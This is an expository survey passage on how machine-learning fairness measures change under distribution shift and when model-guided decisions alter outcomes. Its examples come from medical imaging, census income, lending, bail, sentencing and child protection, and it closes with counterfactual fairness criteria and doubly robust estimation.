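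Models with better overall performance in Boston also performed better elsewhere, but fairness was less predictable. For fluid around the lungs, the models with the smallest gaps between age groups in Boston also had the smallest gaps elsewhere, with a correlation of 0.98. For collapsed lungs, the correlation was −0.50 when the groups were white men and Black women, so models that looked fairer in Boston tended to be less fair outside it. Of the 16 combinations of condition and attribute, five had a negative correlation, three had a positive one below 0.5, and the other eight had one of at least 0.5. Because these correlations only compare models with one another, a correlation near 1 could occur even if every model's gap had doubled.

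Yang and colleagues also traced how such gaps arise. One model, trained on X-rays from Stanford, wrongly labelled ill men and ill women as healthy at almost the same rate at Stanford. In Boston, that error rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, and this difference produced the gap.

In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues found similar variation outside medicine, between US states. They trained models on census survey data from one state to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then tested the models in the other 49. The racial gap in acceptance rates varied substantially from state to state and could move in either direction.

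### Finding out which mechanisms moved

To explain their results, Schrouff and colleagues designed a test of which mechanisms differ between two sites. Using a causal graph, they check whether each variable's distribution given its direct causes is the same at both sites. Comparing averages isn't enough, because a variable's average can differ simply because its causes differ.

Suppose a condition affects 10% of younger patients and 30% of older patients at both sites. If half the source patients and 80% of the target patients are older, the condition affects 20% of the source and 26% of the target, even though its mechanism is the same. The test corrects for this by reweighting the patients. A classifier predicts each patient's site from the direct causes of the variable being tested, here age. Its probabilities are used to calculate weights that give both sites the same age mix. With equal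 numbers of younger and older patients, the condition affects 20% of patients at both sites, so there is no reason to draw an arrow from the environment variable $S$ to the condition. If the risk for older patients in the target were 40%, the weighted figures would be 20% and 25%, and a significant difference would justify an arrow.

Images have too many dimensions to compare this way, so the researchers compared the predictions that a model trained on the source data made from the images.

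They checked the test on data where they knew what had changed. When they compared random samples of the same dataset, the test wrongly detected a difference 2% to 8.5% of the time, close to the intended 5%. When they removed some young acne patients from one copy of the data, it detected the changes in age and acne and detected no change in the images.

In another check, Schrouff and colleagues shuffled the labels at random in one copy of the data. Shuffling changes the distribution of images given the label, since the images labelled as acne no longer show mostly acne. The test missed this large change, but they counted the result as a success because they had not altered the images. The test's failure to find an arrow is therefore poor evidence that the arrow is absent. They themselves advise using the test to find possible problems, not to certify that a mechanism is stable.

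The test showed that every part of the graph differed between the US and Colombian skin data, so the shift was compound. The Colombian patients were older, three conditions had different frequencies among people of the same age and sex, and the images differed even among people of the same age, sex and condition. In the comparison with Australia, 25 of the 27 condition categories had different frequencies.

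The intensive-care shift was also compound. Patients in the cardiac units were older and more often male, and they differed in earlier illnesses and treatments even after reweighting. The test found no direct effect of the unit on laboratory results or length of stay, but it had little power to detect one. A classifier given the variables used for weighting could tell the two kinds of unit apart with 87% accuracy, so the two sets of patients overlapped little. The researchers think most of these differences come from the reason for admission, which the model did not include.

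This is direct evidence that real shifts can be compound, but the researchers chose the two applications to show fairness failing. Yang and colleagues report statistically significant differences between hospitals in both base rates and image features for most groups. Their tests can't show whether the shifts were compound, because a pure prevalence shift changes both. The datasets are also so large that even small differences will be statistically significant.

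### Corrections made before the move

Correcting a fairness gap in the source may not help in the target. Schrouff and colleagues adjusted the intensive-care model's predictions to meet equalized odds across age groups in the general units. This reduced the violation there almost to zero and the accuracy gap from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, however, the same adjustment raised the violation from 0.05 to 0.16 and the accuracy gap to 11.4 points.

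A likely reason is that the model was inaccurate for different age groups in the two types of unit. An adjustment that makes up for poor accuracy among 45- to 64-year-olds in the general units isn't needed in the cardiac units. Correcting for demographic parity did less harm. The acceptance gap in the cardiac units was 0.078 with the correction and 0.066 without it, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs.

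Ding and colleagues found a similar result for demographic parity in experiments on census data. They set separate thresholds by race using national data, which cut the gap between white and Black people from 17.7 points to 0.3. But when they fitted thresholds in one state, the model could violate demographic parity again in another.

More varied training data did not solve the problem in the skin experiment. Schrouff and colleagues added the Australian cases to the US training set, roughly doubling it. The largest gap between age groups was then 4.3 points on a mixture of US and Australian test cases but still 11.4 points on Colombian cases.

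Choosing among models by their fairness on the source data is also unreliable. Yang and colleagues compared several rules for picking one of the X-ray models with acceptable accuracy. The model with the smallest fairness gap on the source data was often not the fairest on other data. Picking the model whose internal representation held the least information about group membership worked better on average across 42 combinations of dataset, condition and attribute.

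All of these tests used shifts between real datasets. In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) simulated shifts to search for ones that make a fairness practice fail. Their program infers a causal graph from a dataset. The data usually leave the direction of some arrows open, so the program tries the possible directions, estimates the strength of each arrow and generates artificial datasets from the resulting models. It discards artificial people who are too unlike those in the real data, then retrains a model on pairs of these "neighbouring" datasets and looks for a pair on which the practice has conflicting effects on fairness.

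Monjezi and colleagues tested two corrections on five datasets, with three learning algorithms for each. The threshold optimizer, which sets group-specific thresholds as Hardt and colleagues proposed, was robust in 5 of the 15 cases. Calibrated equalized odds, which is designed to even out error rates while keeping scores calibrated, was robust in 2. For one algorithm on census income data, the threshold optimizer reduced the gap in true positive rates by 0.10 on one artificial dataset and increased it by 0.27 on another.

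The program searches for bad cases, so these counts don't estimate how often the corrections fail in practice. A correction can also be called "robust" without having worked. In the robust cases that the paper names for the threshold optimizer, the optimizer changed the gap by at most 0.03 in either direction, so it may have had little effect. The program also retrains the model on every dataset, so the experiment tests whether general advice holds up, not whether a finished model stays fair.

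The same study simulated a prevalence shift by changing how often the positive outcome occurred, but only for practices that select features. On a dataset of 297 heart patients, keeping only the highest-scoring features increased the gap in true positive rates by up to 0.16. With so few patients, some of that increase could be noise.

### Change over time

In the census data, fairness was much more stable over time than between states. Ding and colleagues trained models on national data from 2014 and tested them on each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, but the racial gaps in acceptance rates and in true positive rates stayed almost constant. A model corrected to meet demographic parity in 2014 still met it in 2018. The sample was large enough that the margin of error on a national gap was only about 0.3 points, so the tests would have detected all but small changes.

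Chen and colleagues found that the features in these data hardly changed over those years. This explains the result for demographic parity, since acceptance rates are unlikely to change much when the features are stable. The result may therefore not extend to a recession or a pandemic.

The veterans' records that Davis and colleagues used cover a longer and less stable period, with 1.74 million operations in all. Besides the pneumonia model, they built models for death and readmission, and they tested all three every quarter. The results differed by outcome, group and measure:

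| Measure | Between Black and White patients | Between women and men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Gap widened for pneumonia; stable for readmission | Gap widened for all three outcomes |
| Calibration | Gap generally stable for all three outcomes | Gap narrowed for death and pneumonia |

The gap between groups sometimes stayed stable or narrowed while a model got worse. The readmission model became less accurate overall, but by similar amounts for Black and White patients. The pneumonia model's calibration became more equal between the sexes because it got worse for men and stayed the same for women.

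The pneumonia model's widening racial gap shows why the timing of a fairness check matters. In 2013, the share of healthy patients correctly left unflagged was slightly higher for Black patients. That share then fell faster for them, and the gap ended up wider in the other direction, so it must have closed at some point in between. A check at that point would have found the model fair by this measure.

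Davis and colleagues also tested what happens when a hospital updates its models. Whenever a model's overall calibration worsened, they recalibrated it on recent patients of all groups together. They updated the death model twice, the readmission model six times and the pneumonia model four times. The updates made the pneumonia model more accurate for both racial groups but did not close the gap between them. In the readmission model, the updates returned the accuracy gap between the sexes to near its original size. In the pneumonia model, the updates improved calibration more for men, who made up 91% of the patients, and so restored a gap between the sexes that had been narrowing.

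These models ran on past records and did not guide care. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) studied a system in use, the home valuations that set property taxes in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. Fairness there means valuing cheap and expensive homes at the same share of their sale price. In the county's southern suburbs in 2017, cheaper homes were valued at a higher share. A home that sold for 10% less than another typically had a valuation about 5% higher relative to its price.

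The county keeps its valuations fixed for three years while prices move. Between 2017 and 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of southern neighbourhoods but rose by only about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. This was a concept shift, because homes with the same features now sold for different prices. It reduced the bias against cheap homes by nearly a fifth while the 2017 valuations were still in force.

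The county then introduced a machine-learning model, area by area. In Chicago in 2021, the model removed about half of the bias against cheap homes, although the statistical evidence was borderline in some of Liu's analyses. In the southern suburbs in 2023, the model made no detectable difference. Rising prices had already removed part of the bias, and prices then stalled in the neighbourhoods where they had been rising fastest, which left the new valuations there too high. Someone who studied only one of these areas could easily have attributed the housing market's effects to the model.

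Evidence on credit is more limited. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) reports that the racial gap in a credit model's acceptance rates varied between about 0.01 and 0.03 across test years, and the gap in true positive rates between 0.01 and 0.08. The largest changes were in 2020 and 2021, but the study simulated recession conditions for those years, so these results don't show how much fairness changed in real lending.

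### Detecting a real change

Checking a fairness gap regularly takes more data than it may seem. In the 2013 test data of Davis and colleagues, the pneumonia model's true positive rate was 17.9 points lower for women than for men. The 95% confidence interval was wide (1.4 to 34.4 points) because the test set included at most about 60 women with pneumonia. With one quarter's data, a clinic could not tell a real change of five points from chance. The researchers therefore looked for trends over the whole ten years and used a stricter significance threshold than usual, but they did not fully correct for how many trends they tested.

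*KAISEN* (2026) applies CUSUM, a method from industrial quality control, to gaps in error rates between patient groups. CUSUM adds up how far each new measurement lies beyond its expected range and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit, so many small deviations in the same direction can trigger it, while isolated ones tend to cancel out. A higher limit means fewer false alarms but slower detection, so *KAISEN* reports both the average time to a false alarm and the delay between a real change and the alarm. The paper describes this as an initial probe and notes that little other work applies such methods to fairness in clinical AI.

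Legal requirements do not yet account for this problem either. For example, New York City requires a bias audit of hiring algorithms every year, but Liu argues that audits should instead happen when the market changes.

### Language models

For a language model, new data often means a different prompt. Studies of these models usually count stereotyped answers or compare answers about different groups, so their results don't correspond directly to criteria such as equalized odds.

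*HALF* (2025) compared models in realistic uses across several fields and found that low bias in one field was not a reliable sign of low bias in another. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested smaller changes in *Contextual StereoSet*, keeping the stereotypes fixed and varying only the setting described in the prompt. Every model they tested on this contrast chose more stereotyped answers when the prompt was set in 1990 than when it was set in 2030. Presenting the observer as an outsider to the group changed the rate of stereotyped answers by up to 13 points. Because the researchers wrote these prompts, the results show how sensitive a bias score can be to context, but not how biased the models are in ordinary use.

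Some of the variation in scores is unrelated to any shift. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the same model could give different patterns of answers when the test was repeated, and that even models with low measured bias could be unstable. *Position* (2026) reports that changing "a person" to "one person" in a prompt altered the demographic mix of the people in generated images. Attributing a difference between two scores to a new population or a new use therefore requires repeated runs and identical prompt settings.

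Other patterns do carry over. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) had two copies of the same model discuss a question, gave one a demographic identity, and measured how often each changed its answer. Across eight open-weight models, the behavioural signals were stable over three fairness benchmarks. This makes the measurements more useful, but the stable pattern may itself be a bias.

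*Bias after Prompting* (2025) tested how older Llama, Falcon and Mistral models work out whom a pronoun refers to. With several kinds of prompt, the models were more accurate for male pronouns and for sentences that matched gender stereotypes about jobs. Before any adaptation, the largest Llama model was less biased than the other models were with their best prompts.

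## How a change in decisions alters measured fairness

The veterans' pneumonia model never guided anyone's care, so it could not have caused the changes in its fairness. But a model that guides care can change the outcomes it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues named this performative prediction in 2020.

### The same people with different recorded outcomes

Mishler and Dalmasso, in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, isolate this effect by holding the population fixed. Nobody's group, features or potential outcomes change, and the only thing that differs before and after deployment is who gets the treatment $D$. Each person's recorded outcome is the potential outcome under the decision they got:

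$$Y = (1-D)\,Y(0) + D\,Y(1).$$

Let $W$ stand for a person's group, features and anything else that influences both the decision and the outcome, and let $\pi_t(W)$ be the share of such people who get the treatment at time $t$. Then

$$P_t(Y=1 \mid W) = (1-\pi_t(W))\,P(Y(0)=1 \mid W) + \pi_t(W)\,P(Y(1)=1 \mid W).$$

Only the treatment rate $\pi_t$ depends on time. If it changes and the treatment has an effect, the recorded risk of people with the same features will generally change too. This is a concept shift, even though the people are the same. Demographic parity therefore survives, but error rates and predictive values can change.

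Suppose a hospital used the pneumonia model to give flagged patients extra care that halved their risk. Of 10,000 patients, 230 would have developed pneumonia under the usual care. The model flags 166 of them and misses 64. With the extra care, only 83 of the flagged patients develop pneumonia, but all 64 missed patients still do. The true positive rate falls from 72% to 56%, although the model is no worse at finding patients who need help.

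If the model had started with the same error rates for both races and only White patients got this care, its true positive rate would then be 16 points lower for White patients. An auditor might conclude that the model worked poorly for them, even though they were the only patients it had helped.

### A loan example

Mishler and Dalmasso illustrate the problem with a simulation of lending. The outcome is whether an applicant becomes a homeowner, and the treatment is a loan. In group 0, 80% of applicants have a high income, compared with 60% in group 1. Without a loan, a low-income applicant becomes a homeowner with probability 0.3 and a high-income applicant with probability 0.8. A loan multiplies the odds by ten, which raises these probabilities to 0.811 and 0.976. At first, lenders approve 30% of low-income and 80% of high-income applicants in both groups.

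The first model predicts home ownership from income alone. With a cut-off of one half, it predicts that high-income applicants will become homeowners and low-income applicants won't. It meets predictive parity because income has the same relation to home ownership in both groups.

Lenders then approve more low-income applicants in group 1, perhaps as a form of affirmative action, and change nothing else. The paper shows the results as curves. The figures here are our calculations from its parameters, for 1,000 low-income applicants in group 1:

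| | 30% approved | 90% approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Become homeowners without a loan | 210 | 30 |
| Become homeowners with a loan | 243 | 730 |
| Do not become homeowners | 547 | 240 |
| Negative predictive value | 0.547 | 0.240 |
| Chance of not owning a home without a loan | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The negative predictive value stays at 0.547 in group 0, so a model that met predictive parity now has a 31-point gap between the groups. Its accuracy for group 1 also falls, from 78% to 66%. The model looks unfair to group 1 because lenders helped that group. The applicants are the same, and 307 more of them own homes.

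The bottom row of the table describes what would happen without a loan, so it stays the same whatever the lenders do. Mishler and Dalmasso therefore prefer criteria that use potential outcomes, such as counterfactual equalized odds.

This model never met equalized odds, because the groups have different shares of high-income applicants. As approvals rise, the gap in false positive rates narrows from 16 points to 3, but the gap in true positive rates widens from 14 points to 24, so whether the lender seems to have become fairer depends on which rate someone checks.

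The second model flags anyone whose value of a random number exceeds 0.5, which is about 31% of each group. The number is unrelated to income or home ownership, so the model meets equalized odds, with true and false positive rates of 31% in both groups. If lenders then approve every flagged applicant in group 1 and otherwise decide as before, we calculate that 91% of flagged applicants in that group become homeowners, compared with 75% of the others. The true positive rate in group 1 rises to 35% and the false positive rate falls to 14%, while both stay at 31% in group 0. The lenders' decisions have broken equalized odds by making home ownership in group 1 depend on the random number.

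These results depend on the assumption that one person's loan doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. A large lender that approved 90% of applicants might push up house prices and make it harder to buy a home without a loan. In that case $Y(0)$ would change as well, and even the values in the bottom row of the table would change.

### Whose outcomes get recorded

Decisions also determine which outcomes can be measured. A bank must lend to people to learn whether they repay, and a court must release defendants to learn whether they would miss their trial. This problem, called selective labels, can make a fairness correction fail, as Kallus and Zhou (2018) show in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*.

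Suppose two groups each contain 300 people who would repay a loan, of whom 100 have a low credit score, 100 a middle score and 100 a high score. In the past, the bank lent to all 300 in group $a$. In group $b$, it lent to those with high scores and half of those with middle scores, but to nobody with a low score. Its records therefore contain 300 repayers from $a$ but only 150 from $b$.

The bank now wants equal opportunity, with a true positive rate of two thirds in each group. In group $a$ it can accept people with middle and high scores, who make up 200 of the 300 repayers. In group $b$, 100 of the 150 recorded repayers have high scores, so accepting only high scores appears to give the same rate. But among all 300 people in $b$ who would repay, this rule accepts only one third. Because the bank's old policy treated $b$ more harshly, the new threshold for $b$ is too strict.

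Kallus and Zhou call the cause "disparate benefit of the doubt". They write the remaining gap as the difference between the two groups' corrections. A group's correction is its true positive rate in the whole population minus its true positive rate in the records. Here the correction is zero for $a$ and minus one third for $b$, so the gap is one third. They also prove that the gap can persist when the old policy was selective in both groups, if it was sufficiently more selective in one.

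Kallus and Zhou tested this on New York City's stop-and-frisk records, which cover only the people whom police chose to stop. They trained a model to predict who was carrying a weapon and adjusted its thresholds so that it wrongly targeted 11% of innocent people in every racial group. They then reweighted the records to match the racial make-up of each police precinct. The estimated share of innocent people wrongly targeted was still 11% for white people, but 14% for Black people and 20% for white Hispanic people.

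This estimate assumes that, within a precinct and racial group, the people police stopped resemble those they did not stop. This assumption is doubtful because the model's inputs include the officers' reasons for suspicion. The study is more convincing as evidence that a correction can fail outside the recorded population than as an estimate of how often this model would target innocent New Yorkers.

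Reweighting can in principle remove the problem. If a bank keeps records of rejected applications, it can estimate each applicant's chance of having been accepted and give more weight to accepted applicants who had a low chance. This works only if the recorded features explain the old decisions well enough, and it cannot work for people who had no chance of being accepted. In the example, the bank never lent to anyone in $b$ with a low score, so it has no such borrowers to reweight.

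Demographic parity avoids this difficulty because it doesn't involve outcomes. The bank can calculate its acceptance rates from the applications alone.

### When decisions change people's features

In the cases so far, people's features have stayed the same. But repaying a loan often raises a borrower's credit score, and defaulting lowers it. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) study what happens to a disadvantaged group when a bank meets a fairness criterion under these conditions.

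In this model, the chance of repayment depends only on the score. The bank lends to applicants in each group whose scores are above a threshold. People without loans keep the same score on average, so the effect on a group is the sum of its borrowers' expected score changes divided by the size of the group.

Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. A loan then raises the borrower's expected score if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. The bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repayment, so it profits on average only when the chance is above 80%. In a group of 1,000 people, 200 have a 90% chance of repaying, 300 have a 70% chance and 500 have a 40% chance.

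| Share of the group that gets a loan | Average change in score |
| --- | --- |
| 20% (the bank maximises profit) | +7.0 |
| 50% | +8.5 |
| 80% | −3.5 |

Under demographic parity, the group does better than under profit maximisation if the bank lends to half of its members, but its average score falls if the bank lends to 80%. The bank is most likely to lend at the higher rate when the group is small and the larger group has good scores, because lending more to the small group then sacrifices less profit than lending less to the large one.

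Liu and colleagues use the term "outcome curve" for the relation between the lending rate and the average change in score. They prove that profit maximisation never lowers the average score if, as in this example, a loan needs a higher chance of repayment to be profitable for the bank than to raise the borrower's expected score. Demographic parity and equal opportunity can each raise the average score, lower it or leave it unchanged. Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group if that group has the higher true positive rate under profit maximisation.

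The case for fairness criteria is stronger when the bank underestimates a group's scores. The bank is already lending that group too little, so extra loans are more likely to go to people who can repay them.

In this model, the probability of repayment at a given score stays the same, so the decisions cause a covariate shift. This shift can break demographic parity, unlike the concept shift in Mishler and Dalmasso's example. An organisation that expects its decisions to affect people therefore needs to know whether the decisions will change outcomes, features or both.

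Later simulations followed lending for longer. *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes a study in which D'Amour and colleagues simulated many rounds of lending by a profit-maximising bank and by one that enforced equal opportunity. The second bank gave the disadvantaged group significantly more loans, but the gap in credit scores widened. Which bank was better for the group depends on whether one values access to credit or credit scores more.

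The simulations also showed that two groups can have equal true positive rates in every round but unequal rates overall. For example, suppose a bank accepts 50% of the people who would repay in the first year and 80% in the second, in both groups. If group $a$ has 100 such people in the first year and 300 in the second, the bank accepts 72.5% of them over the two years. If group $b$ has 300 and then 100, the bank accepts 57.5%. An audit of the combined data would find a 15-point gap that does not exist within either year.

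Rejected people may also stop applying. In *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues simulate applicants who leave after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing how a lender treats their peers. Some apparent gains in fairness in the simulation came from disadvantaged applicants dropping out. An auditor cannot detect this from rates among the remaining applicants, and would also need to track who applies.

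People's responses to decisions could also help make those decisions fair. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) considers people who change their behaviour according to what they stand to gain or lose from a classification. It constructs a two-stage mechanism that uses these incentives to achieve fairness while differences between groups remain, but the mechanism has to treat the groups differently.

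### Retraining on the new data

A natural response is to retrain the model whenever its effects show up in the data. Perdomo and colleagues worked out when repeated retraining converges. Each model $\theta$ produces its own distribution of data, $D(\theta)$. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest error on the data it produces, so that retraining would leave it unchanged.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) restate the main result in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*. If each of two different models is retrained on the data it produces, the distance between the new models is at most $\epsilon\beta/\gamma$ times the distance between the old ones. Here $\epsilon$ measures how strongly the population reacts to a change in the model, $\beta$ measures how sensitive the training objective is to a change in the data, and $\gamma$ measures how sharply the objective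 curves around its minimum. If $\epsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below 1, repeated retraining converges to a stable model.

Yes-or-no decisions can break these conditions. In the loan example, raising approvals to 90% gives low-income applicants in group 1 a 76% chance of becoming homeowners. A retrained model that used both income and group would then predict home ownership for them. Lenders who gave extra loans only to people with a negative prediction would cut approvals back to 30%. The chance of home ownership would return to 45%, the next model would predict that these applicants won't become homeowners, and the cycle would repeat indefinitely.

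A stable model also isn't necessarily fair. It has the lowest error on the data its own deployment produces, but it can still have large gaps between groups unless the training objective penalises them. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that Jin and colleagues also found that deployment can undo fairness, and proposed an algorithm to preserve it from one deployment to the next.

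Selective labels make retraining even less reliable. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that a model retrained only on accepted people can end up as far as possible from the right one, even if the population doesn't react. In their example, everyone would repay, but the lender rejects the type of applicant that makes up 90% of the population. Retraining on the other 10% drives the model's single parameter to its maximum. Retraining on everyone's outcomes would drive it to zero, and the lender would accept everybody.

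Their remedy is to give each rejected applicant a range of plausible repayment probabilities, based on accepted applicants with similar features, and to train the model against roughly the worst case in that range. They tested this in a version of Liu and colleagues' lending simulation, with a penalty for violating demographic parity and 400 rounds of retraining. Their method came closer than the others to the model a lender would have reached if it had known every applicant's outcome.

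The method requires an assumption about how quickly the chance of repayment can change with the score. Data on accepted applicants can't show how quickly it changes below the threshold, so a lender would need to accept a few applicants at random to estimate this.

### Field evidence on changed decisions

The examples above assume that decisions change differently for different groups. Studies of courts and child protection agencies show that this happens, though the changes are smaller than the 60-point rise in the loan example.

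In the early 2000s, Virginia introduced a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies and used it to recommend that judges keep low-risk offenders out of jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared sentences before and after the change, with offenders outside the policy as a control group. Overall incarceration did not change, but sentences became shorter for people with low scores and longer for those with high scores.

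Young defendants, who tend to have high scores, became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated relative to older ones. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points, so a simulation that assumed full compliance would have greatly overstated the change. Judges had long treated youth as a reason for leniency, and they continued to do so despite the scores.

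Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that racial disparities widened across the state as a whole, although they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants. Disparities did grow in the courts that responded most to the score, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same high score.

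These sentences also affected the outcome that the tool predicted, since incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years. Virginia therefore met both conditions for Mishler and Dalmasso's concept shift, because the treatment rate changed differently across groups and the treatment reduced reoffending. But even if prison prevents every offence, a 4-point rise in incarceration can lower the recorded reoffending rate of young defendants by at most 4 points. The effect on the tool's predictive value could be larger if the extra prison sentences went mainly to defendants with high scores. Judges also seemed to use the score less over time, so the results of an audit soon after its introduction might not have held in later years.

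Decisions can change even when a model's predictions don't. Kentucky judges already had risk scores for people awaiting trial when the state began recommending against money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants in June 2011. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the line between moderate and high risk. One explanation is that judges expect less blame for a mistake if they followed official advice. Defendants who avoid money bail are more likely to be free before trial, and only free defendants can miss a court date. A new recommendation can therefore change a score's recorded accuracy even when the score stays the same.

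The best evidence that a tool can change decisions comes from a randomised trial in child protection, *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025). The trial covered 4,681 cases and gave social workers a risk score for some reported families but not others. The overall rate of investigation stayed the same. Without the tool, workers investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children, even after accounting for risk. With it, they investigated low-scoring Black children significantly less often, at about the same rate as other low-scoring children. Grimon and Mills found no distinguishable increase in harm to offset this, but Black children made up only about 4% of the sample, or fewer than 200 cases.

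This tool predicts whether the agency will place a child in foster care within two years. Placement normally follows an investigation, so if the agency investigates fewer low-scoring Black children, it should record fewer placements among them. The tool's negative predictive value for Black children would then rise, even if they were no safer than before.

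## Criteria based on outcomes under a fixed decision

Suppose a school wants to predict which pupils will fail an exam so that it can tutor them, and everyone who gets a tutor passes. The sessions clash with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor then has a higher false positive rate for boys, because some of the boys it flagged got a tutor and passed. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to argue that the model's predictions for these boys were correct, and proposes comparing predictions with the outcome each pupil would have had without a tutor.

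### Two criteria that ignore the treatment rate

Counterfactual equalized odds requires $R \perp A \mid Y(0)$, where $Y(0)$ is again the potential outcome under a baseline decision, such as no tutor, usual care or release before trial. Counterfactual predictive parity requires $Y(0) \perp A \mid R$, or

$$P(Y(0)=1 \mid R=r, A=a) = P(Y(0)=1 \mid R=r, A=b) \quad \text{for every } r.$$

In a bail court, this means that among defendants with the same score, the same share of each group would miss their court date if released. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* prints this condition with $A$ and $R$ swapped. Read literally, the swapped version would require the model's output to carry no information about $Y(0)$ within a group, making the model useless. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) uses the name "counterfactual predictive parity" for a condition on decisions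 instead of predictions. This condition requires that, among people who get $D=0$, the outcome under $D=1$ does not depend on the group.

Why do these criteria survive a change in treatment rates? For a fixed model whose output depends only on features and group,

$$P(R=1 \mid Y(0)=y, A=a) = \frac{\sum_x P(R=1 \mid x,a)\,P(Y(0)=y \mid x,a)\,P(x \mid a)}{\sum_x P(Y(0)=y \mid x,a)\,P(x \mid a)},$$

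$$P(Y(0)=1 \mid R=r, A=a) = \frac{\sum_x P(R=r \mid x,a)\,P(Y(0)=1 \mid x,a)\,P(x \mid a)}{\sum_x P(R=r \mid x,a)\,P(x \mid a)}.$$

The right-hand sides contain only the model's rule, the baseline risk of people with given features, and how common those features are in the group. If all three stay fixed, changing the treatment rate $\pi_t$ does not change either criterion. Ordinary criteria use $P(Y=1 \mid x,a)$ in place of the baseline risk, which makes them depend on $\pi_t$. A change in how well the treatment works does not affect the counterfactual criteria either, since $Y(1)$ does not appear in the formulas.

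A model that meets an ordinary criterion does not necessarily meet the counterfactual version. Coston and colleagues derive the exact conditions under which it does. For predictive parity, their condition is in effect that, among people with the same model output, treatment prevents bad outcomes in the same share of each group. They think this is unlikely where an agency treats one race more often than another at the same level of risk, or where the treatment works better for one group.

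When the groups differ in how often $Y(0)=1$, the two counterfactual criteria conflict just as the ordinary ones do. Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, choose equalized odds because, under one assumption about decisions, it gives people with the same need the same chance of treatment in every group. The assumption is that decision-makers use only the model's output and other information that, among people with the same $Y(0)$, is unrelated to both the output and the group. The Virginia judges who stayed lenient towards young defendants with high scores violated this assumption, so an equalized-odds score would not have guaranteed equal treatment across age groups.

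Neither criterion accounts for whom the treatment helps. In a variant of the school example, girls can attend the sessions, but the tutor helps only boys. A model could meet counterfactual equalized odds and still send girls to tutoring that doesn't help them. Coston and colleagues recommend their measures for agencies that aim to act on the riskiest cases, as child protection agencies do. They suggest other measures when the aim is to treat the people who would benefit most.

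### Estimating an outcome that nobody recorded

Records show $Y(0)$ only for people who did not get the treatment. Testing the model on those people alone can give misleading results, because they usually differ from those who did. Using everyone's records requires three assumptions.

The first assumption, consistency, is that a person's recorded outcome is their potential outcome under the decision they got, whatever decisions other people got. The second, no unmeasured confounding, is that treatment is unrelated to $Y(0)$ among people with the same recorded features. This fails if nurses give extra care to patients who look frail but don't record the frailty. The untreated patients are then healthier than treated patients with the same records, so the estimated baseline risk is too low. If nurses notice frailty more often in one group, this error can create a false fairness gap or hide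 a real one. The third, positivity, is that people with any given set of features have some chance of going untreated.

Under these assumptions, the baseline risk $P(Y(0)=1 \mid x,a)$ equals $P(Y=1 \mid x,a,D=0)$, the recorded risk among untreated people with the same features. An analyst could therefore fit a model to the untreated people and use it to predict $Y(0)$ for everyone. Both research teams prefer a doubly robust estimator, which also corrects that model's mistakes. It uses two fitted models: $\hat\mu_0$, the predicted risk without treatment, and $\hat\pi$, the predicted chance of treatment. For each person, the analyst calculates

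$$\hat\varphi = \hat\mu_0 + \frac{1-D}{1-\hat\pi}\,(Y-\hat\mu_0).$$

For a treated person, $\hat\varphi$ is the predicted risk. For an untreated person, it is the predicted risk plus the prediction error, which is scaled up so that this person also represents similar people who were treated.

A doubly robust estimate of baseline risk is correct if either the outcome model or the treatment model is correct. Suppose 80 of 100 patients with identical features got the treatment. Of the 20 who didn't, 6 had the outcome, so the baseline risk is 30%. If the outcome model wrongly predicts 20%, it predicts 4 cases among those 20 patients, which is 2 too few. If the treatment model is right, each untreated patient counts five times, so the 2 missing cases become 10. Adding 10 to the 20 cases predicted for all 100 patients gives the correct 30%. If the outcome model is right and the treatment model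 is wrong, the prediction errors for the untreated patients sum to zero, so the weights don't affect the estimate. If the outcome model predicts 20% and the treatment model wrongly puts the chance of treatment at 50%, each untreated patient counts only twice and the estimate is 24%.

The values of $\hat\varphi$ then replace the outcomes. To estimate a group's counterfactual true positive rate, the analyst divides the sum of $\hat\varphi$ over the group's flagged members by the sum over all its members. The false positive rate uses $1-\hat\varphi$ in the same way, and the positive predictive value is the average of $\hat\varphi$ among flagged members. Mishler and colleagues fit the two models on one part of the data, calculate $\hat\varphi$ on another part, and then swap the parts. Each record's $\hat\varphi$ therefore comes from models fitted to other records, which limits bias from overfitting.

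### How far observed and counterfactual measures disagree

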